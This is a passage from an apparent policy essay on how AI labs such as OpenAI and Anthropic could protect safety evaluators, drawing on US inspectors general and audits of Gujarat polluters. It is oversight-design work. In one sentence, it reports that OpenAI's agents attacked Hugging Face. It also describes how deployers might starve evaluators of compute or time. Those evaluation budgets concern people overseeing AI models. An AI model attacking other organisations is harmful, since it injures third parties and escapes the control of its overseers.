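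After the merger, Jain's team nevertheless produced the findings that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. A weak reporting line evidently doesn't rule out effective evaluation, but it does make the result depend more on the individuals involved, and several experienced people have left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke's departure alongside those of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment.

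### The Safety and Security Committee

A committee of directors sits above the leadership. OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He had left the committee by September 2024 (Morris, 2024). *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a news story from the same month, compared the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about online content. Unlike OpenAI's committee, which is made up of OpenAI directors, the Oversight Board has no Meta directors among its members.

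The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter chairs it. Paul Christiano, a researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

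Christiano brings the committee technical knowledge that few directors have. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has also criticized the industry, including OpenAI, for not being on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

He also presents a familiarity threat by GAO's standards, because he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a training method that uses human feedback. The five-year gap makes this less serious. In his government role, he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This recusal is the proper safeguard, but the government loses his help with work he had been doing there.

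Accounts of the committee's power differ. The Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Jordan News reports that it has final authority over the release of new models, whereas under the Preparedness Framework it can only review the leadership's decisions. These accounts are consistent if the committee can halt a launch that the leadership has approved but doesn't have to approve each one.

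The committee's independence from the company is also incomplete. The Foundation holds a large stake in the company, so a cancelled launch could reduce the value of the Foundation's assets. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. OpenAI does face some outside pressure toward independence, because it made commitments about its governance during year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those commitments will be harder to drop than promises it made only to itself.

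### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson was the lead writer of the safety reports in which OpenAI publishes its test results. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his central argument, which concerns a method OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. Robinson wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

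Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He did not accuse anyone of hiding results. His complaint about the rush between launches points to soft capture rather than a deal to stay silent.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. According to The News International, he also argued that new regulations and laws would not be enough by themselves.

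An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this concerns technical controls and doesn't address a complaint about pace. The company had also just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and had stopped training its most advanced models, which are better answers to that complaint.

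Robinson's account draws on 12 launches, so it is probably better evidence of OpenAI's normal habits than a few weeks of caution are. The press also reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and his resignation.

### The two companies compared

Neither company is known to have an internal audit function for safety, and Anthropic's policy doesn't provide for one. Anthropic's yearly outside review does some of the same work, but a firm that visits once a year cannot track a warning as it moves through the company.

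The table compares the two main policies. Neither policy includes a protected budget for evaluators, which matters a lot if Robinson is right about the lack of time.

| | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A member of staff serves as Responsible Scaling Officer; not stated who appoints or removes the officer | The chief executive or a designee appoints the advisory group for one-year terms |
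| Budget | The officer oversees resources; no separate budget stated | No separate budget stated |
| Reporting | Experts report to the chief executive and the officer, who then inform the board and the trust | The advisory group reports to the leadership; a board committee can review decisions |
| Access to results | At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report | Employees can request a summary, with limits for sensitive material |
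| Publication | A Risk Report every three to six months; the company discloses each redaction | Test results and reasoning for major launches; the company may redact or summarize them |
| Veto | The chief executive and the officer decide together; the board and the trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role | The advisory group has no veto; the leadership decides and the board can reverse it |

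## Who appoints the evaluator and who can remove it

Dismissal is the most direct threat to an evaluator. In the collusion model, it works like other threats, by reducing what the evaluator gains from an honest report. Appointment matters too, because an official who picks a compliant evaluator has no need to threaten them. US inspectors general have worked under written rules on appointment and removal for almost fifty years, and those rules were severely tested in January 2025.

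### How inspectors general get and lose their posts

The president nominates 35 of the 70 inspectors general, mostly at cabinet departments and large agencies, and the Senate confirms them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the heads of the audited bodies appoint the other 35, of whom 30 serve at smaller agencies and five in the legislative branch. Inspectors general must be chosen without regard to party, for their integrity and their ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigation. A council of inspectors general vets and recommends candidates, but the president or agency head chooses.

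The president can dismiss an inspector general at a department or large agency, and the head of a smaller agency can dismiss its own. In nearly all cases they can do so for any reason, but since December 2022 they have had to give both houses of Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons". According to Law&Crime, a judge said the change was made because President Trump had cited only a "loss of confidence" when he fired inspectors general in his first term.

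The 2022 law also limits when an inspector general can be put on forced leave. *Watchdogs at large* (Brookings, 2020) describes how recent presidents, under the older rules, announced a removal and then put the official on leave for the 30-day notice period, so the notice did not protect the official's work. President Biden removed the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board under the new rules in 2024.

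Some offices have stronger protection, as the table shows.

| Inspector general of | Who can remove | Grounds | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A department or large agency | The president | Any, with reasons to Congress 30 days ahead | Indefinite |
| A smaller agency with a single head | The agency head | Any, with reasons to Congress 30 days ahead | Indefinite |
| A smaller agency run by a board | Two-thirds of the board, in writing | Any, with reasons to Congress 30 days ahead | Indefinite |
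| The Postal Service | Seven of nine postal governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission | Only for cause, such as neglect of duty | Seven years, renewable |
| The Capitol Police | All voting members of the police board | Any, with written reasons to Congress | Five years, up to three terms |

### Appointment and output

Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, tested whether these legal differences affect what the offices do. They studied 54 offices that existed throughout the period from April 2005 to September 2015, and used each office's 21 half-yearly reports to count the audits it completed and the investigations it closed. They then checked whether these counts rose or fell when the presidency, the majority in Congress or the agency's leadership changed. An office insulated from politics should keep completing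 audits and closing investigations at about the same rate through such changes.

Offices with Senate-confirmed heads produced more than offices with agency-appointed heads. But output also varied with who was president and how close the office was to the president. Kempf and Cabrera saw no evidence that anyone was directing the offices' work.

The result modestly supports outside appointment. Senate-confirmed inspectors general mostly serve at the larger agencies, so the effect of the appointment is hard to separate from the effect of the agency. Counts also don't measure what matters most here, which is whether an office will pursue a case that would embarrass the secretary. An office can avoid that case and still close a hundred small ones.

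Audits and investigations also followed different patterns. Kempf and Cabrera suggest that audits, which they class as oversight before the fact, are implicitly political. Testing a model before launch is also oversight before the fact, so an AI evaluator may face more pressure than an investigator working after an accident.

### Vacancies and acting officials

Outside appointment is slow and can fail. Brookings found that more than a quarter of inspector general nominations between 1981 and 2016 failed, and that successful ones took an average of 104 days to get through the Senate. In President Obama's last year, Senate Republicans blocked all 12 of his nominees.

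GAO measured the resulting gaps for fiscal years 2007 to 2016. Of the 32 offices that needed a Senate-confirmed head, 20 spent more than a year in total without one. Of the 32 offices whose heads the agency appoints, 12 did. The State Department had the longest gap, at 5 years and 258 days, and for nearly all of that time the White House nominated nobody.

During a vacancy, an acting inspector general runs the office with the same legal powers as a permanent one. In 2017, GAO surveyed nine people who had served as acting inspectors general for more than a year and a random sample of 185 employees from offices with long vacancies. At least eight of the nine said their temporary status had made no difference to planning and carrying out work.

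A majority of their staff also saw no effect on most of these questions, but almost a quarter thought that having an acting head had hurt the office's ability to finish reports on time and to take on high-risk issues. About 16% thought that having an acting head had made it harder to get documents from the agency promptly, while 7% thought it had helped. The acting heads themselves disagreed about the effect on morale, with four reporting harm and three an improvement.

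The staff's answers probably deserve more weight, because the acting heads were judging their own independence, which people do badly. But a few staff comments favored acting heads. Several employees said that a deputy who became acting head already knew the office. One thought the office had got more done under an acting head who had no interest in a further political appointment.

An acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason to please whoever fills it. The permanent inspectors general in GAO's survey thought acting ones looked less independent, especially when they were applying for the post. *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness* (Hudak and Wallack, 2016) describes an extreme case at the Department of Homeland Security. The department's acting inspector general, Charles Edwards, was seeking the nomination when whistleblowers alleged that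 he had ordered them to remove damaging information about the Secret Service from a report. A Senate subcommittee later found that he had edited or delayed reports to suit department officials, some of whom were his friends.

Caution may be more common than such favors. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on "Watchdogs Needed"* reports that current and former staff thought acting heads prefer short projects that avoid controversy. This is weaker evidence than GAO's survey because Brian leads the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group that wanted the vacancies filled.

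Acting officials are also easier to replace. In 2020, other inspectors general chose Glenn Fine, the Defense Department's acting inspector general, to oversee more than $2 trillion of pandemic spending. President Trump soon replaced him at the Defense Department, which disqualified him from the new role. At the Transportation Department, the president made a political appointee the acting inspector general while he was still running one of the department's agencies, which made him responsible for reviewing his own work.

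Congress responded in the 2022 law. When an inspector general at a large agency leaves, a deputy they named in advance now takes over automatically. The president can choose someone else only after giving Congress 30 days' notice, and that person must have worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 days of the previous year.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump fired most of the inspectors general at the main departments. *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the court case that followed, reports that the White House personnel office sent each official a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off the officials' access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons that the 2022 law requires.

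Counts of the dismissals differ. Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* gives 17, the Clearinghouse says "over a dozen", and the Congressional Research Service counts 18. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) explains most of the difference. By its count, the president fired 17 inspectors general on the Friday night and an 18th, at the US Agency for International Development, soon afterward.

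That last dismissal came a day after the inspector general published a report on the harm done by the administration's funding freeze and mass layoffs at the agency. Eichenthal and colleagues call it retaliation. Whatever the motive, other inspectors general could see the sequence of events. Observers can learn the same lesson from a visible dismissal as from the visible job offers in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, even if no one states a threat.

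Eight of the dismissed officials sued. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate them. Courts normally order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, and she held that losing 30 days in the job did not meet that test, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress the proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

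She did not decide whether the act's limits are constitutional or whether the officials were owed back pay, and she paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides how to proceed with motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial.

The 2022 law required notice before an inspector general could be dismissed, but it didn't make dismissal impossible or, so far, attach serious consequences to it. The breach was easy to prove because no notice had been given. But the proof came eight months later, long after the offices had come under other leadership, and by then the breach turned out to be hard to repair.

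The administration nominated replacements for four of the eight plaintiffs' posts between March and May 2025, but vacancies stayed high through 2025 and 2026. The Congressional Research Service attributes this partly to the pace of nominations and Senate action. It also cites reports that political appointees now hold management posts in some inspectors general's offices, a sharp break with earlier practice. Rules on removing an inspector general don't prevent such appointments, and a political deputy can slow a report while the inspector general remains in office.

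### What *Trump v. Slaughter* may change

The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Congress's power to limit the president's freedom to dismiss the commissioners who jointly run the Federal Trade Commission. It therefore bears on every rule that lets a president remove an official only for cause. The Congressional Research Service considers its effect on inspectors general unclear.

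The notice rule could survive a challenge because it is a much weaker limit than removal for cause. The president can still dismiss any inspector general and only has to wait a month and explain why. Inspectors general also investigate and report, whereas the Federal Trade Commission can act against private companies. But a president who claims full control of the executive branch can object even to a month's delay.

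A rule that inspectors general can be removed only for cause would be harder to defend. In 2020, Brookings called the constitutionality of such a rule unclear because the Supreme Court had just struck down a similar one for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Brookings thought the court's reasoning might still permit one for inspectors general. The dispute over removal power also extends to ordinary staff. *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in October a federal judge in New York rejected the administration's argument that the main civil service law usurps presidential power.

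These doubts affect evaluators in federal agencies far more than those in private labs. The president's constitutional powers don't stop a company from promising, in a contract or its bylaws, to dismiss its head of evaluation only for cause.

### The price of stronger protection

Eichenthal and colleagues want Congress to consider fixed terms and removal for cause. One of them, Lucy Lang, is New York State's inspector general, so she has direct experience of the job but also an interest in protecting it.

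A fixed term gives each new administration a lawful chance to choose its own inspector general, which should reduce the temptation to fire the incumbent. It also limits how long a weak inspector general can stay. But Brookings found that fixed-term posts have longer vacancies, with more failed nominations and slower confirmations. The Postal Service's inspector general post is only one case, but it fits this pattern. It has both a fixed term and for-cause protection, and it had been empty for 19 months when GAO counted in September 2017.

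An evaluator who is near the end of a renewable term and wants another is in much the same position as an acting head who wants the permanent job. A single long term avoids this problem, but the organization then loses good people on a set date.

Allowing removal only for cause protects an evaluator who reports unwelcome facts, but it can also protect one who is slow or has poor judgment. A bill the House of Representatives passed in 2020 gave inspectors general for-cause protection but no fixed term, so one who avoided the listed offenses could have stayed for life. The list included "inefficiency", which is broad enough to cover many reports that a department dislikes, so much depends on who decides whether cause exists.

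For-cause protection may also isolate an evaluator, since an agency head who can't dismiss the evaluator can still stop inviting them to meetings. When Congress considered this protection for inspectors general under President George W. Bush, GAO assembled a panel that included inspectors general and their supporters. Most members opposed the protection because they feared it would cut inspectors general off from the agency head and the rest of the agency.

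Having a body other than the one under review appoint the evaluator addresses the root of the problem. GAO's general counsel argued in 2009 that independence grows with the distance between the appointing authority and the audited body. Critics reply that presidential appointment can politicize the job. The president is also fairly close to a cabinet department, since he appoints its secretary. Presidential appointment does add the requirement of Senate consent, but this has led to the long vacancies that GAO recorded.

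### The head of evaluation in a lab

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group need approval from the chief executive, or a designee, each year to stay on. Anthropic's policy sets no rules for dismissing its Responsible Scaling Officer. Both arrangements offer little protection compared with the rules for inspectors general.

There are some good reasons to let the chief executive choose the head of evaluation. The executive usually knows which candidates can design a good test, can fill a vacancy in days, and will listen more readily to someone he or she trusts. The arrangement is weak when the two disagree about a launch, because the executive is then both a party to the dispute and the evaluator's employer.

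If the board appointed the evaluator instead, the evaluator would answer to people who don't run the launch. Few directors can judge a candidate's technical skill, so they could ask experienced evaluators from outside the company for a shortlist, as the council of inspectors general recommends candidates. To prevent a hasty dismissal, the company could adopt the rule for smaller agencies with boards and require two-thirds of the directors to agree in writing. The chief executive would not have a vote.

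A delay in replacing the evaluator would do more harm in a lab than in a government department. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled its successor and published the safety document for the next model within 75 days, while the Senate takes 104 days on average to confirm an inspector general. A lab therefore needs a named deputy from the evaluation team who takes over automatically when the post becomes vacant. Otherwise the chief executive can appoint an ally in the interim, or launch a model before the post is filled.

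The findings that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra came from a team with an interim head, so an interim head can deliver very bad news. But a company shouldn't rely on that. It can lower the risk that an interim head will withhold bad news by setting a date for the permanent appointment and having someone other than the deployer choose who gets it.

The officials dismissed in 2025 lost their work when the agencies cut off their access, and the court's finding did not restore it. A company can disable an employee's account in minutes, so a lab's notice rule would need to preserve the evaluator's access and authority until the board has voted, except where there is evidence of a security threat or serious misconduct. The rule should also set the remedy in advance, for instance by barring the release of any model under review until the board has heard the evaluator in person. This would discourage a company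 from dismissing an evaluator to speed up a launch, but a poor evaluator could also use the bar to delay a release, so it should expire after a few weeks.

### When the board can change

A board can protect an evaluator only while its directors keep their seats. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats. An evaluator who relied on those directors would have lost their protection that same week. A founder who holds most of a company's votes can usually replace the board without such a crisis.

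A trust can help if its members don't owe their places to the chief executive or the shareholders. Anthropic, for example, could give its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in appointing and dismissing the head of evaluation. But the trustees are outsiders and would probably depend on the company for much of what they know about the evaluator's work. Customers and the public also can't vote the trustees out if they protect the wrong person.

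The Postal Service's rule, which requires the consent of two separate bodies, suggests a sturdier design. If a lab's board and its trust both had to approve the evaluator's dismissal, a chief executive who had won over new directors would still need the trustees' consent. This works only if different people choose the members of each body. At OpenAI, the boards of the company and the foundation share a chair, so a second vote there would add less protection than it seems to.

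A company can also send its reasons for dismissing an evaluator to someone it can't replace. For OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware are obvious candidates, since OpenAI has already made governance commitments to them. They would need the power to act on those reasons, because in January 2025 President Trump dismissed federal inspectors general without giving Congress the reasons it was legally entitled to.

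## Who pays for the evaluation

An evaluator with a secure post still depends on whoever funds the work. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different way of choosing and paying auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

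### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study's category chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, but a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

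The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this class themselves.
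- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. For particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, auditors under the old rules reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and put 73% in the band between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

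The back-checks did not show the cluster just below the limit that appeared in the auditors' reports. If plants had caused it by cleaning up only as far as the law requires, it would have appeared in both. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just under the limit was cheaper than properly measuring and documenting a low one.

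Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Under the new rules, auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. Selecting more honest firms therefore doesn't explain the improvement, which strongly supports relying on how evaluation is structured rather than on the evaluators' character.

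Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

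The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the plants that cut pollution were the dirtiest ones and most of them stayed over the limit. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

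More frequent checks alone seem to have achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same team's report to its funder, gives preliminary results from a parallel trial that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors caught more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers think too many steps still separated an inspection from the threat of punishment.

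### Which of the reforms mattered

The four reforms came as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so the evidence is weaker for any single reform than for the package.

The accuracy bonus has the most support. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so another change at that point could explain the jump. Back-checks also have tentative support. Auditors reported more accurately soon after an unexpected back-check at a plant under the old rules.

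A higher fee alone would probably have done little. Firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income, yet they still filed less accurate reports at plants under the old rules. A firm that began doing the work properly received about 21,000 rupees more per audit but spent about 26,000 more on travel, sampling and laboratory analysis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

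The parts also depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. If auditors aren't paid enough to cover the cost of measuring, random assignment only spreads bad audits more evenly. In terms of the collusion model, the package made false reports easier to discover, rewarded accuracy and made it harder for a plant to reward a lenient auditor.

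In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither the auditor nor the regulator can choose who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. The researchers tentatively estimated that their version cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warned that two years may be too short to see how people adapt, since the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

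### How far pollution audits resemble AI evaluation

Like the Gujarat auditor, an evaluator in a lab is paid by the organization it tests, which is the main problem for both. If a lab's models repeatedly scored just below the level that would trigger extra safeguards, the board should ask for a back-check. This would be weaker evidence than the same pattern in Gujarat, because a lab releases only a few major models a year.

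Two teams that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. AI evaluation depends more on judgment, much of which goes into choosing the tests and deciding how hard to push the model. A back-check that reran the same script could therefore reproduce the original result without revealing that the test was weak.

Random assignment is also harder in a lab. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could do the work. A lab may have only a handful of people who can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and the same probably applies where an evaluator needs time to learn a lab's systems.

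The Gujarat regulator could also shut a plant down, whereas a lab's evaluator often reports to the managers whom a delay would hurt. Better reports may change little if nobody is willing to act on them.

The lesson that transfers best is to give the evaluator a budget that is large enough for the work and that the deployer doesn't control. A product manager usually can't replace the company's testers with a more lenient firm, but may be able to leave them short of staff, computing power or time. US inspectors general have long faced this kind of pressure.

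### How inspectors general get their money

An inspector general's budget request goes through the agency under audit before it reaches the president and Congress. Under a 1988 law, presidentially appointed inspectors general have a separate line in the agency's budget, so everyone can see what they receive. Inspectors general appointed by agency heads had no such protection when the Project on Government Oversight surveyed 64 inspectors general around 2008. Some of the 49 who replied said agency heads had refused to request money for their offices, or threatened to withhold it, after unwelcome reports. One needed the agency head's approval for all spending, even on contract audits.

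Congress added another protection in 2008. The president's budget must show how much each inspector general asked for, and an inspector general can add a comment if the president's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work. According to Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, the Transportation Department's inspector general used those words about a proposed 13% cut for fiscal 2027. The same budget would give inspectors general at cabinet departments an average of 12% less than in 2024, with cuts of 28% at Interior and Justice. Congress sets the final amounts, and as of that request, it had not let their average funding fall since 2024.

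Even so, the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the average cabinet department's inspector general's office had 19% fewer staff at the end of May 2026 than in December 2024. An administration can cut staff through layoffs, paid departures and unfilled vacancies even if Congress keeps the budget level. In the six months from October 2025, these offices issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than their average for 2020 to 2024.

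The staff losses probably explain only part of this decline, because President Trump had also dismissed most of the inspectors general at these departments and the government shut down for 43 days during the period. GovExec's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes the Partnership as nonpartisan but critical of the president's workforce policies. Still, the three offices that lost the largest share of their staff, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, each more than half. Most investigations are optional, so a short-staffed office can drop them first. A short-staffed AI evaluation team would probably keep the tests the company has promised to publish and drop the open-ended search for new dangers.

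Lending staff to the organization under review is another way to weaken an evaluator without cutting its budget. Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues (2025) report in *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* that the Social Security Administration's inspector general lost about 14% of its staff in six months. Some of its trained auditors and investigators went to handle benefit claims in the agency's field offices. A lab could weaken its evaluator the same way by borrowing testers to help finish a product.

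### The funds withheld in October 2025

The council that coordinates the inspectors general, known as CIGIE, trains their staff, reviews allegations against them and runs many of their websites. Much of its income comes from member offices, which contribute in proportion to their own funding. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) records $39.2 million in uncommitted funds on September 30, 2025, including money for a committee that oversees pandemic spending.

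But the council couldn't spend its money for the new year until the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, released it. On September 26, the office told the council it would not release the money. Three days later, Collins and Grassley (2025), two senior Republican senators, wrote to the office's director that Congress had already appropriated the funds. They accepted that the office might want to review the council's work but saw no reason to close the council in the meantime.

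Funding for the inspectors general's council stopped on October 1. At least 15 inspectors general's websites with whistleblower hotlines went offline, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). The White House said that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and had in some cases lied to the public. Dorgelo and colleagues say it gave no evidence for this. In November, after pressure from Senate Republicans, the budget office released nearly $4.3 million, enough to run the council until January 30.

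A common pool thus protected the council from any single agency that disliked its work, but not from the office that controlled the payments. A lab's equivalent of that office is the team that allocates computing power. Even if the board approves a generous budget for evaluation, the testers will get no computing power if that team puts their jobs at the back of the queue. The council also had an ally in Collins, who chairs the Senate committee that decides on spending. A lab's evaluator would need a director with similar influence.

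The council's future is uncertain. In the summer of 2026, a House committee approved a bill to abolish it and give its work to the same budget office, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). American Oversight, a campaign group that opposes the bill, reported in September that the full House had not yet scheduled a vote.

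GAO's own inspector general asked again in the autumn of 2026 for a guaranteed minimum budget, according to the blog post *Who Watches the Watchdog?* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). A minimum makes it harder to punish an office by cutting its budget, but the cabinet departments show that an office needs more than money.

### Staff, computing power and time

An AI evaluator's budget has three parts: people, computing time, and days between receiving the model and the planned release. Each limits what the others can achieve. Extra chips are little use if nobody has time to read the results, and a large team can't finish a month-long study in a week. (How a company pays individual testers, including in its own shares, is a separate problem.)

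OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team, Superalignment, that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team did research and didn't approve releases, but it depended on the company for computing power just as an evaluator would.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

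The pledge was weak even as written. It promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also published no yearly schedule, so the team could wait a long time before anyone could show that the company had broken its promise.

The main safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI still don't give evaluators a separate budget, and outsiders can't tell from a list of test results how many people did the testing or which tests they ran out of time for. For each major release, a lab could publish how many people tested the model, how much computing time they used, and how many days they had with the final version. It could do this without revealing anything dangerous about the model.

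### A share of training compute

Suppose a lab promises its evaluators computing time equal to 2% of what it used to train a model. (The figures here are only illustrative.) If training took 100 million chip-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour 100 million times over, the evaluators are entitled to 2 million. The amount they can actually use before the release is

H = the smaller of rC and 24nda

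Here C is the training compute that the lab counts, r is the promised share, n is the number of chips the evaluators get, d is the number of days they have with the finished model, and a is the fraction of that time when the chips are available. The deployer can keep the 2% promise and still reduce any of the other terms.

| What the deployer does | Chip-hours usable before release |
|---|---|
| Provides everything the rule intends | 2,000,000 |
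| Reuses an old base model and counts only 5 million chip-hours of new training | 100,000 |
| Supplies 2,000 chips and delivers the finished model ten days before release | 480,000 |
| Does the same, but gives other jobs priority half the time | 240,000 |
| Charges 1.5 million chip-hours of safety training to the evaluation budget | 500,000 |

Reusing a base model, as OpenAI planned to do after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, is normal practice, so the situation in the second row can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. A small amount of extra training can change how a model behaves, so the evaluators may need to repeat most of their tests. The rule should therefore also count the compute used to train the base model.

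Another option is to fix the budget as a share of release compute, the computing power that will serve customers. If the lab expects to use 50 million chip-hours in the first three months, a 2% share gives the evaluators 1 million. This works better for a cheap update to a popular product. But before the release, the figure is a forecast, and if the lab makes that forecast, it can halve the budget by halving the forecast. If the lab waits for the actual figure, the evaluators get their budget after the decision to release, when it can pay for monitoring but not for the tests that should have come first.

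The formula also leaves out people. Ten testers who each read 50 records of the model's behavior a day will get through 5,000 in ten days, which is only 5% if the tests produce 100,000. Other AI models can sort through the rest, but someone must check their work too.

Time is probably the easiest part to cut. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the full 2 million chip-hours would cost $4 million, while delaying a major product by two weeks could cost far more. A lab under commercial pressure may therefore give evaluators plenty of compute but little time. This would fit David Robinson's complaint about the rush between launches at OpenAI.

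A better rule would begin the testing period when the evaluators receive the finished model and pause it whenever their chips are unavailable. With 8,000 reserved chips, available 90% of the time, they would need about 12 days to use 2 million chip-hours. If the deployer supplied only 2,000 chips, they would need about 46 days, so supplying too few chips would delay the deployer's own release. If the deployer changed the model during testing, the testing period would restart for any test that the change could affect.

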